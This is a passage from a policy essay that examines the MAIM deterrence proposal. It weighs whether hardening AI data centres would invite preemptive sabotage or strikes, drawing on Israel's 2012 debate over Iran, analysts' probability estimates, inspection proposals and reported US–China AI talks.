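A state would also find this kind of immunity harder to give up. Under the 2015 agreement Iran reduced its stock of uranium, and inspectors could weigh what was left. A state could let inspectors count its chips, but it could not easily prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

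## Would protecting an AI cluster invite an early attack?

If a country starts to bury its AI clusters, spread them out or guard them more closely, a rival that fears them might decide that an attack would work this year but not in three years. Barak thought Israel was in this position. Defenders of MAIM warn that such protection could lead to conflict, while several of their critics think it would help keep the peace.

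### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They start from the claim that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the danger lies less in any one weapon than in how quickly that country could invent new ones, perhaps including some that would neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. The country could not reassure anyone by promising restraint, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia "would not take solace in American assurances" of peaceful use. Developers might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten even their own country's allies.

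The three therefore predict that states will disable threatening projects "rather than wait for a rival to weaponize a superintelligence against them", a prediction Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. Barak similarly reasoned that the last chance to stop a weapon may come before it exists.

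The attackers would start with covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every government expects this, the argument goes, none will try for dominance.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. But under MAIM, a state would attack a rival's project to stop it, even though the rival had not attacked anyone. In September 2025, three months after American bombers hit Fordow, Hendrycks and Khoja called this "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

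MAIM works only while clusters remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise governments not to harden AI projects "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". If a rival did so anyway, despite earlier, milder attacks and demands for transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not name these steps, but presumably mean heavier attacks.

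An anonymous defender of MAIM wrote more bluntly, in a comment below Wildeford's article, that a state "can threaten to maim a project attempting to build a large underground datacenter". This applies Barak's argument to AI, since the attack would have to come before the datacenter was finished. The comment is not part of the original proposal.

### Does protection provoke or deter?

Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, describe the opposite approach. A country could harden its clusters so that a rival would not expect an attack to succeed, a strategy known as deterrence by denial. It could also promise massive retaliation, and hide how advanced its AI was so that the rival could not tell where or when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney admit this is risky, but think it "isn't obviously riskier" than MAIM without strong coordination on where the limits are.

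Mazarr, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to prevent war. He argues that nuclear deterrence held in the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes that work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, but do not present this as a way to win the race.

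Karl Mueller gives a further reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He writes that most measures that protect an AI programme give a country little power to attack, so they should not make a rival insecure in the way that new weapons would. This is true of walls and air defences, but the rival fears the AI, and protection would let its owner finish it undisturbed. Mueller accepts that a government has to choose at some point: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

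Part of this dispute is about timing. An attacker has a reason to hurry while a bunker is being built and to give up once it is finished. Mazarr's argument fits a country that already has this protection better than one still building it. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning fits the construction period, which could last years, since they think defending against all the present weaknesses would take significant time and effort.

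The two sides also disagree about whether anyone has a window now. Hendrycks and Khoja think that powerful states could cripple today's AI projects, because security at most companies is lax and the supply of the best chips is fragile. Mazarr summarises an earlier essay in which he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, there is little or no window for hardening to close. Rafi Eitan's view of Israel in 2012 had the same implication, because a state that can't do significant damage now has no reason to rush. In the simulation of attacks on chips and factories, the delays were about one to five years, which falls between the two positions. Whether a window exists therefore depends on how much delay a government would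 consider worth a war, which Barak never specified either.

How a country protects its clusters may matter as much as whether it does. Powell's work on sudden shifts in power suggests that many small improvements at many sites would alarm a rival less than one huge bunker for the best chips, because the bunker's completion would give the rival a deadline for attacking. This is an inference from the general theory and does not appear in the literature on MAIM.

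Protecting a cluster against sabotage but not missiles has its own danger. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile attacks alone, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". Good computer security could have this effect even if no one fortified the building. In their example, a government wrongly believes that its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat believable, the government considers firing missiles at the building, at the risk of nuclear war.

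They also note that even states with leading cyber forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage in this way. If so, the gentler options may already be weaker than MAIM assumes, and better security would remove less than it seems to.

Protection against theft raises a similar problem, because a state that can steal a rival's best model has less to fear from falling behind. The anonymous commenter counts theft as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two countries. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should leave computer security below the highest level and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Those who prefer the race should harden data centres and prepare to train models across separate sites.

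Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the security described in the first list would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. A company probably could not aim for such a narrow range, and probably would not want to.

### Would a government carry out the threat?

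A rival that hardens its clusters has less to fear if nobody would have attacked them anyway. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that threats of sabotage are credible. They point to the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Governments would also have to see training AI, a normal commercial activity, as the provocation, rather than bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

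The RAND essay also argued that a government may continue its AI project despite a threat, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as by continuing until somebody wrecks it. David Abecassis agrees in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can resume from a saved version. In the war games he has attended, the two sides kept sabotaging each other and AI development never stopped.

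Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop anyone. In response to the threats, a determined rival would spend heavily on hardening, leaving less for research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it does not show that the rival would back off. It also means that the threats would cause more of the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid.

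Delaney has put numbers on his doubts. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

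These are one analyst's guesses, but they imply a much higher chance of attacks on American AI than of MAIM working as intended. The first two figures alone give 42 percent, which leaves about 17 percent for the case where China attacks and the United States carries on.

A government would also have to know when to act. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two ways to get this wrong. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a final push towards superintelligence. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a better algorithm. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had taken far less computing power to develop than the officials expected.

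Arnold fears that such uncertainty could lead each side to strike because it expects the other to. A government that thinks it is close to superintelligence, and that its rival has noticed, may attack the rival's forces before they can attack its clusters. This would be pre-emption in the strict sense, which was never Israel's motive in 2012.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear comes from these conditions, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes a false alarm more dangerous. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's progress with near paranoia.

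### Testing the comparison with Iran

Iran's case supports MAIM less than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Iran had no comparable American programme to sabotage in return, so the case provides little evidence about mutual deterrence. Hardening also did not bring a quick attack. The United States bombed Fordow almost sixteen years after Western leaders had exposed it.

Threats and sabotage also encouraged Iran to build underground, first at Fordow and then at Pickaxe Mountain, and drone attacks pushed the UAE towards smaller, hardened sites. If AI powers behaved the same way, each round of sabotage would give the victim a reason to build something harder to reach, and its rival would see that as a further escalation. This is an inference from those two cases; the critics of MAIM don't make this argument.

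Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked it, but both leading AI powers have them. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects their arsenals to discourage large attacks, though not small or ambiguous ones. This difference from Iran weakens the pressure to bomb early more than any other. In the same collection, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, would not let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could move its launchers, use decoys and keep its control systems off any network, and the attacker could never test its plan. On this view, the loser of an AI race would keep its most important protection, so it has less reason to fight to avoid losing.

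Leaders may not share Fearon's view, however, and Mueller stresses that their beliefs will matter more than the facts. Unlike Israel's leaders in 2012, a government that expected superintelligence to defeat its nuclear weapons would think it was about to lose both the ability to stop its rival's project and the ability to deter retaliation for trying.

Israel could risk waiting because the United States could still strike Iran's buried sites later. Neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally that could attack the other's AI clusters after its own chance had passed, so both would face more pressure to attack early.

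China may have another fallback, though. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let American companies reach advanced AI first, then copy the results and put them to use faster. That option would give China something to rely on if it does not attack, as the American bomb did for Israel. Strong protection against theft would weaken that option.

In 2012 Israel and the United States disagreed about where to draw the red line for Iran's nuclear program, but the IAEA could at least weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and AI capabilities have no comparable measure. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could advance in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack. Delaney's review adds that an unclear line can still deter, as when Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft.

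Nobody has defined the threshold at which an AI cluster would justify a strike, and that vagueness could either delay an attack or hasten it. A government that is not yet afraid will find an attack hard to justify, so it will probably wait. A frightened government cannot tell how long it can safely wait, and may act on little evidence. Its rival cannot easily reassure it, either. Iran gained some time in 2012 by turning uranium enriched to 20 percent into reactor fuel, which everyone could see in the next IAEA report. Without a defined threshold, an AI company has no equally visible way to step back.

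Iran's government ran Fordow, which had little value to ordinary Iranians. Private companies own most of the leading American AI clusters, and a cluster that trains models can also serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers. An attack would harm all of them, which weakens the case for striking early.

Private ownership also makes hardening harder to interpret. A company might guard its buildings against thieves, or a Gulf state might bury them to protect against drones, without wanting to dominate anyone. The West suspected Fordow largely because Iran had kept it secret and its size made little sense for a civilian plant. A hardened cluster would be much weaker evidence of hostile intent if its owner had announced it and its purpose made commercial sense. The Iranian case therefore supports Hendrycks and Khoja on the narrower point that hardening alone does not show hostile intent. In their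 example, the rival has also refused to negotiate or be transparent.

**Sabotage short of bombing.** Israel and the United States used cyberattacks as well as bombs against Iran, and the AI powers could use cyberattacks against each other. A state that can do limited damage repeatedly is under less pressure to do it all in one attack. But Stuxnet, the computer worm that broke centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He expects cyberattacks on AI hardware to be similarly limited, because different companies run different machines and could cut the power once they noticed the damage.

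Cyberattacks may not postpone the deadline for a strike. Ruining a training run would delay the model but not the construction of a bunker around the next cluster. Barak could have made a similar objection to Dagan's sabotage. Sabotage would more reliably ease the pressure to bomb if it delayed the protected site or the chips meant for it.

Attack options that involve little expense or risk create a further danger. Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters an attack only if the attacker loses something by trying. A government might launch many cyberattacks, each unlikely to succeed, hoping that nobody could prove its responsibility. Victims might not retaliate for each attack, but they would have every reason to strengthen their defenses.

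### A weaker state with less time

In 2012 Israel had smaller bombs and less time than the United States, its ally. A country far behind in AI might be in a similar position, but without a stronger ally. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete.

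MAIM's threat of retaliatory sabotage would least restrain a country with little advanced AI of its own. Russia, for example, has little for anyone to sabotage in return, so it could accept an exchange in which both sides lost their clusters. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook for the opponent's queen.

Russia has a strong reason not to attack, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons against much more than data centres. Russia's own arsenal also protects it if it falls behind, if Fearon is right. A deliberate war therefore looks unlikely unless Russia's leaders came to believe that their arsenal was about to become useless. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of desperation leading a state into a disastrous war.

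The deadline would also differ from country to country. *Against racing to AGI* notes that deterrence may become unstable if cyberattack and sabotage stop working for only some of the relevant states. An American company might improve its security enough to keep out a less capable country but not China. This would do little to alarm China, but the other country might then have to choose between a missile strike and accepting the cluster. The company and its government might not notice that they had put it in this position.

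American promises, a better bomb and heavier sanctions gave Israel reasons to wait in 2012. A country like Russia might rely on China, which would have its own reasons to prevent American dominance. But it would have to trust an ally whose interests might change, which Barak had refused to do with Obama. Such a country might also accept a share in the benefits of AI. Mueller thinks such rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. But if superintelligence made its owner dominant, the owner could stop sharing the benefits at any time, so the offer is most convincing if Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence is right.

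### What could relieve the pressure?

Iran made Fordow more alarming by failing to declare it when it decided to build. Governments could avoid the same problem with AI clusters by agreeing on disclosure before construction starts. Barnett and Scher suggest early agreements against secret or hardened projects, such as a ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They also think that tracking all AI chips soon would make a secret data centre much less likely. An early ban would be easier to accept because nobody would have to give up a site that had already cost billions.

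Mazarr wants more hardening, so a ban on it would conflict with his strategy. Fordow's history suggests a compromise that neither side proposes, in which states may protect a data centre if they announce it first and let inspectors in. The inspectors at Fordow showed other governments how many centrifuges were running, and so roughly how long those governments could wait, although inspections didn't make the plant any easier to bomb.

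Inspecting an AI cluster would be more intrusive than inspecting an enrichment plant. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected that an inspector who could tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. That might reassure a government worried about weapons, but it would do less to reassure one worried about a civilian model that could do AI research on its own.

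Inspectors would have an easier task if they only had to find and count chips. *Against racing to AGI* observes that the most advanced projects may continue to need clusters large enough to monitor fairly easily, even as methods improve. Barnett and Scher apply the idea of breakout time directly to AI, arguing that rivals must be able to detect and respond to a forbidden project before its owner can finish it. Better monitoring shortens the time to detection, and dismantling data centres or chip factories would lengthen the breakout. Joshi made the same comparison between response time and breakout time against Barak in 2012. The 2015 agreement added inspections to speed up detection and limited uranium and centrifuges to lengthen the breakout.

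Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand such inspections. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to know that the line has been crossed. He would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or at the amount of computing power in one place, where outsiders could check it without much help. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

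An earlier line has another drawback. Zenko objected in 2012 that Barak's zone would justify attacking a capability that might one day lead to a weapon. A line based on the number of chips would likewise justify an attack while the evidence that the chips were dangerous was still weak. Such a line is therefore a good basis for an agreement with inspections, but a much worse one for a unilateral decision to bomb.

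Governments could also promise not to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, though he admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. He is more hopeful because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side would face a single moment of defeat. He concedes that a clear, sudden threshold could change this. Much of his case depends on his forecast of gradual progress, and the case for an early strike depends on the opposite forecast.

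The leading country could promise restraint as well. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI not to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. A mutual slowdown may be more realistic. He argues that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to a slowdown.

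Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI risks at a summit in November 2023, and a year later they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in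 the written statements released after the talks, as it reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The incident channel could help with the false alarms that Arnold fears, because a government that found a training run damaged could ask about it before retaliating. But none of these reported results limits the size of a cluster, lets inspectors into one, or rules out an attack on it. They also don't settle what either country would do if the other started putting its best chips underground. By contrast, the 2013 interim deal with Iran set limits that inspectors could check.
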